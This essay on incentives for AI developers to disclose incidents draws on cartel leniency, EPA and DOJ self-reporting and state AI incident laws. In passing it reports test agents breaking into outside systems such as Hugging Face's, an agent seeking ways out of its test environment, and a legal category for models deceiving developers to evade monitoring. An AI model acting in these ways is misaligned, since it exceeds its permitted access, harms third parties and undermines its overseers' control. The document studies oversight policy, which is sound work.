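A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would create a public counterpart. Its sponsors modelled it on the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalogue of software weaknesses, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs that database, would set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and either build a national database of them or adapt an existing one.

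The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the text that the committee considered, defines a flaw in nearly the same words as *FLARE-AI*, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require harm or intent to harm, and it is broad enough to include a model that looks for ways out of its test environment.

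The bill does less about incidents. NIST would only bring interested parties together to consider a voluntary process for tracking them, and whether one would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would have up to three years after the bill became law to report to Congress, and AI can change a lot in that time. Three years before the 2026 break-ins, no company was running hundreds of hacking agents at once.

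The bill also does not protect outside researchers, or developers that report their own flaws, from liability. This is a serious omission, because its sponsors describe it as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their models. The bill changes neither the penalty F nor the follow-on costs L, and it leaves NIST to work out the rules on sharing reports. It might still attract outside researchers who want a neutral place to send their findings, and developers who expect credit for candour.

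The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but a similar bill from Ross cleared the committee in 2024 and never became law (Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, *Passed Out of House Science Committee*). By mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). H.R. 9333 does not appear to have moved since, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

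### Models that outsiders cannot touch

All these protections help only researchers who can use the system. Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to publicly released models, and *FLARE-AI* is about deployed ones. HackerOne's standard applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it does not expand the list of systems that outsiders may test. A company can therefore offer researchers every available protection while giving no outsider access to its strongest model.

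The restriction to a company's own systems could matter even for known incidents. If a researcher had found and tested the open internet connection at Anthropic's evaluation partner, a promise from Anthropic might not have covered the partner's systems.

Outsiders can still learn something about internal use in two ways. First, a flaw that a researcher finds in a publicly sold model may well be present in the copy the developer uses in-house. The researcher will not know what permissions that copy has or who monitors it, which may determine how dangerous the flaw is. Second, an internal agent can leave traces when it strays into other people's systems, as Hugging Face discovered in July. A firm needs no safe harbor from OpenAI to read its own logs, but it can find these traces only after the agent has left the developer's systems.

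Developers can also invite outside researchers to examine their internal systems, as Anthropic did with David Rein of METR. That arrangement worked much like a disclosure programme that covered those systems, and other developers could copy it. But this access depends on the company's consent, and a company that is hiding a model has a reason to refuse.

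## Cartel leniency and the race to report first

Outside researchers cannot report on a model they have never been able to use, but a company's business partners may know about it. Competition authorities have long made use of such shared knowledge. A cartel is a secret agreement between rival firms to fix prices or divide up a market, so every member can give evidence against the others. In the United States, the first member to confess can escape criminal prosecution, while the others face fines that may reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Each member therefore has to worry that another will confess first, as well as that the authorities will discover the cartel themselves.

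### The 1978 policy and the 1993 reform

The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department first offered leniency in 1978. A company that reported a cartel before an investigation began could avoid prosecution, but prosecutors had wide discretion over whether to grant leniency. A company therefore had to incriminate itself without knowing whether it would be spared. According to the department's *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through Effective Leniency Program*, the policy drew few applications and uncovered no international cartels.

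The division's head, Anne Bingaman, announced a broader policy on 10 August 1993, in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993). Hammond (2002), in *Status Report*, a review of the programme for the division, lists three main changes:

- Immunity became automatic for the first company to qualify, provided no investigation had begun.
- A company could still receive immunity after an investigation had begun, though this was not guaranteed.
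- The division would not prosecute any officer, director or employee who cooperated.

The third change matters because the managers who decide whether a company confesses can go to prison for price fixing. The Department of Justice counts more than 250 people jailed in its antitrust cases between fiscal years 2010 and 2019. Frisch (2016), in *The Effectiveness of the Dutch Leniency Program*, points out that a company might otherwise be reluctant to apply for fear of losing key staff to prison.

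The division received about one application a year under the old policy and more than one a month under the new one. Hammond reports that a second company would often approach the government within days of the first, and sometimes in less than one business day.

A company that reported after another had usually missed the main benefit of leniency, which was avoiding a criminal fine. In the investigation of a cartel in graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, the first company to report paid no criminal fine. The second paid $32.5 million, the third $110 million and a fourth $135 million. Some of the difference may reflect the companies' size or their roles in the cartel, but the case still gives lawyers a strong example to show clients who are deciding whether to report early.

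The department often calls the programme an amnesty, although it has no deadline. It also offers "Amnesty Plus" to companies that were too late to qualify for it. If a company negotiating a guilty plea over one cartel discloses a second, unrelated one, it can receive immunity for the second and a larger discount on its fine for the first. In 2002 about 30 grand juries were investigating suspected international cartels, and more than half of those investigations had started with evidence from an investigation of a different industry.

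### When silence becomes too risky

Suppose two firms run a cartel, and each must decide whether to report it. The table shows what each choice costs a firm, in millions of dollars.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 20 | 100 |
| Firm reports | 30 | 30 |

A convicted firm loses 100. If no firm reports, the authority has a one in five chance of finding the cartel, so each firm's expected cost is 20. Reporting costs a firm 30 in lost cartel profits. For simplicity, a firm that reports always receives immunity.

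A firm that is certain of its partner's silence will stay silent too, since 20 is less than 30. Now let q be the chance that the partner reports. Silence then costs 20(1 − q) + 100q, or 20 + 80q, and the firm reports when

20 + 80q > 30

which means when q is above 12.5%. So a one in eight chance of betrayal is enough to make a firm confess, even though the authority alone would not have frightened it into doing so. The partner is doing the same calculation. If it suspects that the firm is close to confessing, it has more reason to confess itself, and the suspicion can feed on itself.

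Both firms might report, but only one can be first. If each then has an even chance of immunity and the loser pays 100, the expected cost of reporting is 30 + 35q, and the threshold rises to about 22%.

Even an authority with no means of detection could start a race to report. Staying silent would then carry no penalty unless the partner reported, and the threshold would be 30%. Le Coq and Spagnolo found something similar in a laboratory experiment on cartels. When the first to report received immunity, a high fine strongly deterred collusion even when the chance of outside detection was zero. They attributed this to distrust between partners.

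Leniency for latecomers weakens the incentive to report first. If a firm can cut its loss from 100 to 60 by reporting after its partner, the threshold doubles to 25%. Frisch notes that some leniency for second applicants may still be worthwhile if their evidence makes a conviction much more likely. Frisch also reviews models in which leniency backfires. The prospect of a reduced penalty may encourage the offence, as with a standing tax amnesty, and a cartel's leader can threaten to report any member that undercuts the agreed price.

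In practice, cartel members do not always race to report. Zhou and Gartner, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, studied 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. Such applications can still support a prosecution and help customers recover their money, but they come too late to stop the harm. A report that late would be much less useful to a government that wants to know what AI systems are doing now.

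### Estimating an effect on cartels that nobody has found

The rise in applications shows that companies used the new policy, but not whether the policy reduced the number of cartels, because nobody knows how many there were. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to address this problem with a model that infers changes in detection and cartel formation from the number of cartels discovered over time.

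Suppose there are 100 cartels. Each year, 10 new ones form and the authority finds 10% of all cartels, which is also 10. Leniency then doubles the discovery rate to 20%. The authority finds 20 cartels in the first year, and this immediate jump suggests better detection. The pool then shrinks, so if new cartels keep forming at the old rate, discoveries drift back towards 10 a year. If discoveries fall below 10 and stay there, fewer cartels are probably forming, which suggests deterrence.

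Miller applied the model to every indictment and information (a charge filed without a grand jury) that the division issued in cartel cases from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries jumped after the 1993 reform and then fell quickly. Miller concluded that this pattern was consistent with improvements in both detection and deterrence. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background paper for the OECD, adds that the jump still appeared after Miller controlled for the business cycle, the division's budget and the size of its fines.

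The evidence for better detection is stronger than the evidence for deterrence. A fall in discoveries could mean that fewer cartels were forming or that the surviving ones had learned to hide better. Lapenta also points out that Miller's inference assumes the discovered cartels are broadly representative of the hidden ones.

*Birth and Death of Cartels* (Harrington and Chang, 2009) uses how long discovered cartels had lasted to judge whether a new policy works. If it does, the least stable cartels should collapse at once, leaving more stable ones to be discovered, so the average age at discovery should rise for a while. *25 Years of Leniency Programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2019) found that this rise occurred in European Commission and Spanish cases, and that cartels formed after leniency began did not last as long. This method has the same weakness of relying on cartels that were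 caught.

Other studies found different results. Brenner's study of 61 European cartels, as described by Frisch, found that investigations became about a year and a half shorter after the Commission introduced leniency in 1996, but found no sign that the policy deterred collusion. Harrington (2012) contrasts this result with Miller's. Zhou's later study, which focused on the Commission's 2002 revision, did find deterrence. Frisch attributes this to the 2002 rules, which assured the first applicant of full immunity, as the US had done in 1993, and gave later applicants less. Levenstein examined more than 500 cartels that the US prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer cartels forming.

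Leniency seems to bring in confessions that authorities depend on. Borrell and colleagues found that 60 of 89 European Commission cases began with a leniency application. Leniency could plausibly also reduce the number of cartels, but that is much less certain.

### Why applications fell after 2015

Lapenta reports that leniency applications fell by 58% in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021, and by 65% across 51 jurisdictions. The pandemic cannot be the main cause, because the average had already fallen 42% by 2019. Shearman & Sterling reports that applications to the European Commission fell from 46 in 2014 to 18 in 2017.

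Lapenta doubts the most optimistic explanation, that leniency had worked and there were fewer cartels left to report. Lapenta cites studies that suggest the share of undetected cartels is high and has been fairly stable for decades, though the studies rest on strong assumptions.

Authorities may also have come to rely too much on leniency. Once confessions arrive steadily, an authority is tempted to move staff from looking for cartels to processing applications. If it does, firms that stay silent are less likely to be caught. If the chance of independent detection in the earlier example falls from 20% to 5%, silence costs 5 + 95q, and the threshold for reporting rises from 12.5% to about 26%. Lapenta cites modelling by Harrington and Chang in which a leniency programme can increase the number of cartels if it draws enough resources away from other enforcement.

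Lawyers mostly blame private damages claims. Leniency covers the government's penalty, but customers who paid inflated prices can still sue. The firm that confessed may be the easiest target. Lapenta explains that this firm usually has little reason to appeal, so the decision against it becomes final sooner, and courts may hold it liable for the harm done by the whole cartel. Clifford Chance's *Congress Fails to Reauthorize ACPERA* (2020) adds that US plaintiffs race to sue as soon as they hear of a criminal investigation. US courts can also award treble damages, three times the actual loss.

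Suppose the conviction cost of 100 in the example consists of a fine of 40 and treble damages of 60. If the firm that reports must still pay the damages, reporting costs 90 instead of 30, and a firm will confess only if it thinks its partner is at least 87.5% likely to do so.

Congress tried to fix this in 2004 with ACPERA, the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act. Under the act, a successful leniency applicant that helps the plaintiffs pays only actual damages and is not liable for its partners' share. In the example, damages drop from 60 to 20, so reporting costs 50 and the threshold falls to 37.5%. The protection lapsed in 2020, but Congress restored it permanently later that year. In the EU, leniency applicants normally compensate only their own direct and indirect purchasers, and pay others only if the rest of the cartel can't. Claimants there also cannot obtain the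 statements applicants made to the authorities. Brazil and Colombia have limited applicants' damages too.

It is unclear how much these reforms help. Applications also fell in the US, where the relief had been in place since 2004 and the rules on private suits had not recently changed. Competition Law Insight observes that damages awards were rare for years in most EU countries, and that leniency applications rose when awards became more common. In a laboratory experiment that Lapenta describes, the possibility of damages claims reduced applications and made cartels more stable, but the fall in applications was not statistically significant. Damages claims probably deter some firms from applying, but they cannot explain the whole decline.

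More recent figures are mixed. In July 2025, Linklaters' *Leniency is back* described a partial recovery in applications. A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024* counted 21 decided cases involving immunity or leniency in 2024, compared with 19 in 2023 and 18 in 2022. Decisions can come years after the application, so these counts may partly reflect the earlier decline.

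### Who could report an AI developer first?

A race to report an AI developer's secret can happen only if someone outside the developer also knows it. That could be a cloud provider, a contractor that labelled training data or maintained the software that runs the agents, or an evaluator, which may know more than the other two. Anthropic's four break-ins, for example, involved an outside evaluation partner. If the law had required both companies to report such break-ins and waived the penalty only for the first to report, each would have had a reason to check its records and report quickly.

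The incentives are weaker without a duty on both sides. A cartel member confesses to save itself, but a cloud provider that has broken no rule gains nothing from immunity and may lose a valuable customer if it reports the developer. The developer would know this and set q close to zero.

Legislators could also place a duty to report on providers and evaluators, but a developer that saw its evaluator as a rival in a race to report might give it less access. This problem does not arise with cartels, where cooperation is the crime and competition authorities want members to distrust each other. Because a developer's cooperation with its evaluator is useful, the duty would need to be narrow, perhaps covering only serious control incidents.

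A race also encourages companies to report hastily, and hasty reports may need correcting, as Anthropic's July account did. Some competition authorities use a "marker", which holds an applicant's place in the queue while the applicant gathers evidence. An AI regulator could do the same, letting a company secure its place with a short notice and investigate properly afterwards.

Most internal deployments probably involve no partner company that could report first. If a developer runs a model on its own chips and tests it with its own staff, q is zero when only other companies are counted. In the example, the developer then pays 20 by staying silent and 30 by reporting, so it stays silent.

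Employees who know about a developer's undeclared model usually need no immunity themselves, but they can put pressure on the developer if a report from any of them would end its chance of leniency. Suppose ten engineers know about the model and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, which is above the 12.5% threshold, and rewards for whistleblowers could raise it further. But only the developer is racing, because the engineers have no penalty to escape and so no reason to hurry when they suspect that the company is about to confess. The developer can also lower the risk to below 10% by telling only five engineers.

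Amnesty Plus may be easier to transfer to AI, because it can work when a developer acted alone. A developer negotiating a penalty over one incident could receive a discount for revealing a second incident or an undeclared deployment. Because it would already be under investigation, it would have more reason than usual to think investigators might find the rest. But the offer would still depend on a duty to disclose the second matter, and the regulator would have to catch the developer over the first.

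## Corporate self-reporting of environmental, criminal and export violations

A company that broke the law alone has no accomplice who might report it first, so the authorities have to give it some other reason to come forward. In the US, the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations, and the Justice Department declines to prosecute some that report their own crimes. The Commerce Department reduces fines for companies that report their own illegal exports, which can include AI chips that end up in undeclared data centres.

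### The EPA's Audit Policy

The Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, divides a civil penalty into two parts. One depends on how serious the violation was, and the other takes back the money the violator saved by breaking the rule. Under the Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, the EPA waives the whole of the first part for a company that reports its own violation and meets nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
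2. No law required the monitoring, sampling or auditing that revealed it.
3. The company told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering it.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation, whether independently or from a tip.
5. It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days of discovery.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
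8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
9. The company cooperated.

A company that meets every condition except the first has its penalty reduced by 75% instead. In both cases the EPA will not recommend criminal prosecution, but it may still collect the money the company saved by not complying.

Suppose a violation carries a $400,000 penalty for its seriousness and saved the company $100,000. If the EPA finds it, the company pays both amounts, $500,000 in total. If the company reports it after finding it through a systematic audit, it pays at most $100,000, and if it found the problem by chance, at most $200,000. Ignoring follow-on costs, reporting is worthwhile if the probability of detection is at least 20% in the first case and 40% in the second. The lower penalty after an audit therefore gives companies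 a reason to look for violations as well as report them. The EPA also promises not to request audit reports routinely, since companies that expected to hand over every audit might choose not to do them.

The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. An AI developer could easily miss such a deadline. An internal team at OpenAI saw the company's test agents on the internet around 26 May. If the same rule had applied, and the team had enough evidence to start the 21 days, OpenAI would have had to report by about 16 June, weeks before its leaders understood what was happening.

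The EPA offers special terms to new owners who want a clean start at a newly bought facility. A similar offer could suit a company that acquires an AI developer and finds undeclared models, since the acquirer has less reason to protect the people who hid them.

### Companies mostly reported small violations

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often involved record-keeping and reporting than pollution itself. Many companies used the policy, but it may not have uncovered much of what the EPA most wanted to know.

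Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures to the EPA between 1995 and 2020, and the agency denied a penalty reduction because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to EHS Daily Advisor. One denial involved a release that forced people nearby to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death. The EPA published the figure to correct misconceptions about the policy. The figure suggests that officials rarely use this exclusion, but also that companies rarely report anything serious enough to trigger it.

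The reason follows from the first section's model. Suppose a violation has a 10% chance of being detected. For a late form with a penalty of $50,000 and follow-on costs of $2,000, staying silent costs $5,200 on average. Reporting costs $2,000 with a full waiver, so the company reports. For a toxic leak with a penalty of $10 million and follow-on costs of $5 million, silence costs $1.5 million on average, while reporting costs $5 million even with a full waiver. If the leak did serious harm, the eighth condition rules out the waiver and reporting costs $15 million. A sensible company may well fix the leak without reporting it.

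Companies may have reported mostly minor violations because they commit far more of those than serious ones, and because a systematic audit will find a lot of missing paperwork. But the EPA's own enforcement found more serious violations, so the difference probably also reflects what companies chose to report or where they chose to look.

Inspections seem to increase reporting. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if they had recently faced any of several kinds of enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Regulators tend to visit facilities where they expect violations, so some of these may have had more to disclose anyway. Still, the result fits the tax evidence, in which the threat of detection brought far more people forward than the amnesty did.

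*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own violations then improved their compliance and environmental performance compared with similar companies that had not reported. Regulators also shifted their attention away from the companies that reported. This makes the compliance result less certain, because a company inspected less often may have fewer recorded violations even if nothing has changed. The improvement in environmental performance is harder to explain this way, although companies that volunteer may already have decided to clean up.

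So self-reporting may be a good sign about a company even when the violation is trivial. Regulators could reasonably inspect such companies somewhat less often, but they would be unwise to stop inspecting them, since Southwest Airlines also self-reported often.

### When the Justice Department declines to prosecute

The EPA can decline to recommend a prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring one. In March 2026 the department adopted its first self-disclosure policy for all corporate crime except antitrust offences, replacing the separate policies of its divisions and local offices (DOJ's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*). Its current summary, DOJ's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, describes three outcomes:

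| The company's position | What the department does |
|---|---|
| It disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem promptly, with no aggravating circumstances | Declines to prosecute. The company gives up its profits from the offence and compensates victims |
| It cooperated fully and fixed the problem, but does not qualify for the first outcome | Normally signs a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no outside monitor and 50% to 75% off the bottom of the fine range |
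| It qualifies for neither | Decides case by case |

Companies that self-reported used to be less certain of a declination, the formal decision not to prosecute. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces the policy back to a 2016 pilot programme for foreign bribery, under which a company that met every condition was only eligible for a declination. Declination later became the presumption, and in May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division made it a promise, as the Antitrust Division had done for cartels in 1993.

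When there are aggravating circumstances, prosecutors have discretion over the decision. One such circumstance is a criminal case against the company that was resolved in the past five years, or at any time if it involved similar conduct. Earlier versions of the policy also listed involvement by senior management, large profits from the offence and misconduct throughout the company.

To count as voluntary, a disclosure must come before an imminent threat of exposure or a government investigation. The company must also report reasonably soon after learning of the misconduct, and must not already have had a duty to report it to the department. There is no fixed deadline, but Andrews and colleagues cite a department official who said in 2023 that disclosures made within about six months had generally counted as timely. The chemicals company Albemarle waited about nine months, which was too long,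 but it still got 45% off its fine. The aviation company AAR got the same reduction. It came forward without knowing that an independent source had alerted the department, but its disclosure did not count as voluntary, partly because the foreign press had already reported irregularities. By this standard, Google's disclosure after a newspaper called would probably not have been voluntary either.

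If an employee reports a matter both internally and to the Justice Department, the company can still earn a declination even if the department heard first, as long as it discloses within 120 days of receiving the internal report. The employee also has reason to move quickly, since the reward can be up to 30% of the first $100 million in net forfeited proceeds, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Because the exception requires an internal report, it gives companies a reason to make internal reporting easy and to take those reports seriously.

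Many companies still keep quiet, which Andrews and colleagues, lawyers at White & Case, consider reasonable in some cases. The government may never find out, and if it does, the company can still earn a substantial discount on its penalty by cooperating. A company that comes forward has to pay for an investigation of unknown length and may face lawsuits, and the department publishes its decision even when it decides not to prosecute.

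The discount for companies that cooperate after getting caught considerably weakens the incentive to disclose. Suppose a crime earned $20 million and carries a fine of $100 million. A company that discloses gives up the $20 million. A company that gets caught pays $120 million, or $70 million if cooperation halves the fine. Disclosure therefore saves money on average if the chance of getting caught is above about 17% without the discount, or 29% with it. If an investigation and lawsuits would cost $15 million either way, the threshold with the discount rises to 41%. Prosecutors cannot easily abolish the discount because they need cooperation from the companies they catch. They can try to catch more companies, and in October 2026 the department's fraud division issued a directive on corporate enforcement promising an "aggressive, all-tools" approach, as quoted by Crowell & Moring.

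For AI, the policy matters only where there may have been a crime. It could help a developer that finds its staff lied to investigators, but it offers little for an undeclared model that no law required anyone to declare. Its use is less clear when a test agent breaks into a computer system, because US hacking law punishes intentional access and it may be hard to show that any person intended it. A developer that reports a possible crime only to a regulator or a state government generally does not qualify for a declination, though prosecutors may make an exception for a good-faith mistake.

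### Export violations and diverted AI chips

US companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries and buyers. A chip or server maker may sell to an approved customer abroad, then learn that the hardware has gone to an undeclared data centre. It would deal mainly with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the licensing rules and reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. Disclosures of possible crimes must go separately to the Justice Department's National Security Division, as Akin's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* explains.

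Bosch, the German engineering company, went through both processes. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required US licence. Bosch made the products outside the US, but US rules applied because they were made with American technology. Its compliance staff were poorly prepared to advise on these rules, and Bosch missed several opportunities to stop when other companies pointed out that the rules might apply (DOJ's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*).

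Bosch reported its own export violations, and in June 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute on the condition that the company give up its $11.4 million in profits from the sales. The Commerce Department still fined it $36.2 million, half the value of the $72.4 million in shipments, according to BIS (2026). Each agency credited part of what Bosch owed the other, so Bosch was to pay about $3.6 million to the Justice Department and $32.6 million to the Commerce Department, in total about three times its profits from the sales.

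Bosch's fine could have been much higher. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid the statutory maximum of about $252 million, twice the value of the $126 million in goods it shipped (Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026)). At the same rate, Bosch could have owed about $145 million. The gap can't be attributed to disclosure alone, because the two cases differed in other ways, including the goods involved.

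A smaller case more closely resembles chip diversion. Distributors working with a Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, another German company, transferred items to a restricted Chinese chipmaker. Exyte reported the transfers and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum penalty was more than $5 million (Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026)). Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the transactions were worth only about $2.8 million, the items were not especially sensitive, and the distributors were remote from Exyte. Evidently, a company can pay about half the value of the goods even when it reports transfers that others made.

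Suppose a server maker finds that $40 million of its AI hardware has gone to an undeclared data centre in China. At Bosch's rate, disclosure would cost it about $20 million, plus its profits if those are not credited. If it expected the maximum fine of $80 million on discovery, it would come forward if the chance of detection were at least 25%. If it expected a fine equal to the value of the goods, the threshold would be 50%. Either probability may be realistic now that the US is pursuing chip smugglers more actively, including through Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025 (Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*).

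Avoiding prosecution may matter more to the company than the fine, but declinations for export crimes have been rare. A NASA contractor that disclosed an employee's violations in 2025 received only the second declination issued under the National Security Division's earlier policy, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

The seller's disclosure could also expose someone else's secret, much as UBS's customer list exposed tax evaders. The government could learn from it who bought the chips, how they travelled and perhaps where they are. The data centre's operator would get no leniency for the seller's report, and would have to consider that any supplier might make one. But the seller would not know which models were running on the chips, and might know only that they were no longer where the customer had said they would be.

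### Audit, disclose and correct

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines safe harbors using the same pattern as the EPA's policy. A company that finds violations through systematic auditing, discloses them promptly and corrects them can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The paper's recommendation is narrower and would protect only auditors and outside researchers. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if an angry client could sue them over a damaging report. The paper also argues against leaving a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm.

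That protection would make auditing safer but would not give developers a reason to confess. If legislators extended the offer to developers, the EPA's experience suggests that developers would first disclose late filings and outdated documents. A developer whose agent had done serious damage would face large follow-on costs and probably would not get a waiver.

Small disclosures could still be more useful in AI than in environmental regulation. If a law required companies to declare their internal models, an undeclared model would itself be a reporting violation, the kind of violation companies seem most willing to admit. Reports of near misses would be useful too, as they are in aviation. But companies would choose which omissions to admit, and would probably declare an unremarkable coding assistant sooner than a model that had alarmed its own developers.

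An independent auditor could reduce this problem by deciding what was important enough to report. How well that would work depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them, and the two highest are not yet feasible. The findings also might not reach the government, because the paper envisages full reports going to the company's board and executives, and only in some cases to regulators. A regulator offering leniency could require the full report, including a list of what the company did not let the auditor examine.

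Developers also need to be willing to look for violations. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. The EPA's extra discount for systematic discovery would encourage developers to look, as would a promise not to request audits routinely. An AI scheme should probably drop the EPA's second condition, that the discovery be voluntary. If a law required developers to monitor their agents' logs, anything they found that way would not count as voluntary, and the most closely regulated companies would have the least chance of leniency.

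Whether to exclude cases of serious harm is a harder choice. Fully forgiving a developer after a damaging incident would weaken deterrence and might outrage the victims. But a developer offered no reduction in its penalty has little reason to come forward unless exposure is nearly certain. The Justice Department's middle option seems a better model, because a company with a serious case can still get at least half off its fine. A regulator could offer a similar reduction for serious control incidents reported within a few days, while leaving victims free to sue.

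An AI regulator could also keep minor reports from taking up its investigators' time. In 2024 the Commerce Department began letting companies combine minor or technical export violations into a single quarterly report. It also began treating a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as grounds for a heavier penalty. An AI regulator could copy both rules, but the second would have little force without inspections. Inspections would also let the regulator compare what companies disclose with what its inspectors find, as Pfaff and Sanchirico did. If inspectors kept finding serious incidents while companies reported mostly late paperwork, the regulator would know that the scheme was missing the most important problems.

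## Incident-reporting duties and liability relief for AI developers

Unlike a company that uses the EPA's policy, an AI developer whose agent breaks into someone else's systems often has no violation to admit, because the AI reporting laws in force at the end of 2026 cover very few incidents. US officials have demanded that developers report anyway. They have also discussed limiting liability for companies that report cyberattacks, but this relief seems meant for the victims of attacks.

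### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it limits to four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
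- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

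New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta say both use essentially the same definition as California but give developers only 72 hours to report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

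| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
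| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries. This protects developers less than a use restriction would. A journalist can't obtain a report through a public records request, but the state can still act on what it reads, and a plaintiff can still ask the company for its copy.

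Other American laws fill some of the gaps. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. That rule has applied to Anthropic since it went public in November, but it concerns breaches of a company's own systems, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into somebody else's. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that advertises its safeguards while concealing known weaknesses. Merken and Scarcella conclude that companies may still have no clear duty to tell anyone about alarming behaviour they see in testing.

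### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

California officials said that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The state's definition of a reportable incident suggests why. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody died or was injured. Nobody had stolen a model's weights, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

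The fourth kind comes closest, because it does not require an injury. But the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, and that their behaviour revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking into another company's servers is not enough. Fischer and Presta think that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold.

A lower threshold would not have sped up the Hugging Face disclosure, because OpenAI published its account the day after it made the connection, within both the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines. Anthropic, by contrast, took nine days to tell Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip, which would have met a 15-day deadline but not a 72-hour one. OpenAI said nothing about the Australian Medicare portal for a month, which would have missed both.

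European law is less clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so it arguably does not cover the Hugging Face attack either. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway, but the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

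That investigation may well be justified, but it gives other developers a reason to hesitate before reporting something they may not have to report. A clearer definition would help, because a company that knows it must report has less reason to fear that reporting will single it out.

### What a reporting duty does to the incentives

A law that punishes only the failure to report already works much like a full waiver. With F now standing for the penalty for concealing an incident, a company reports when

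L ≤ p(F + L)

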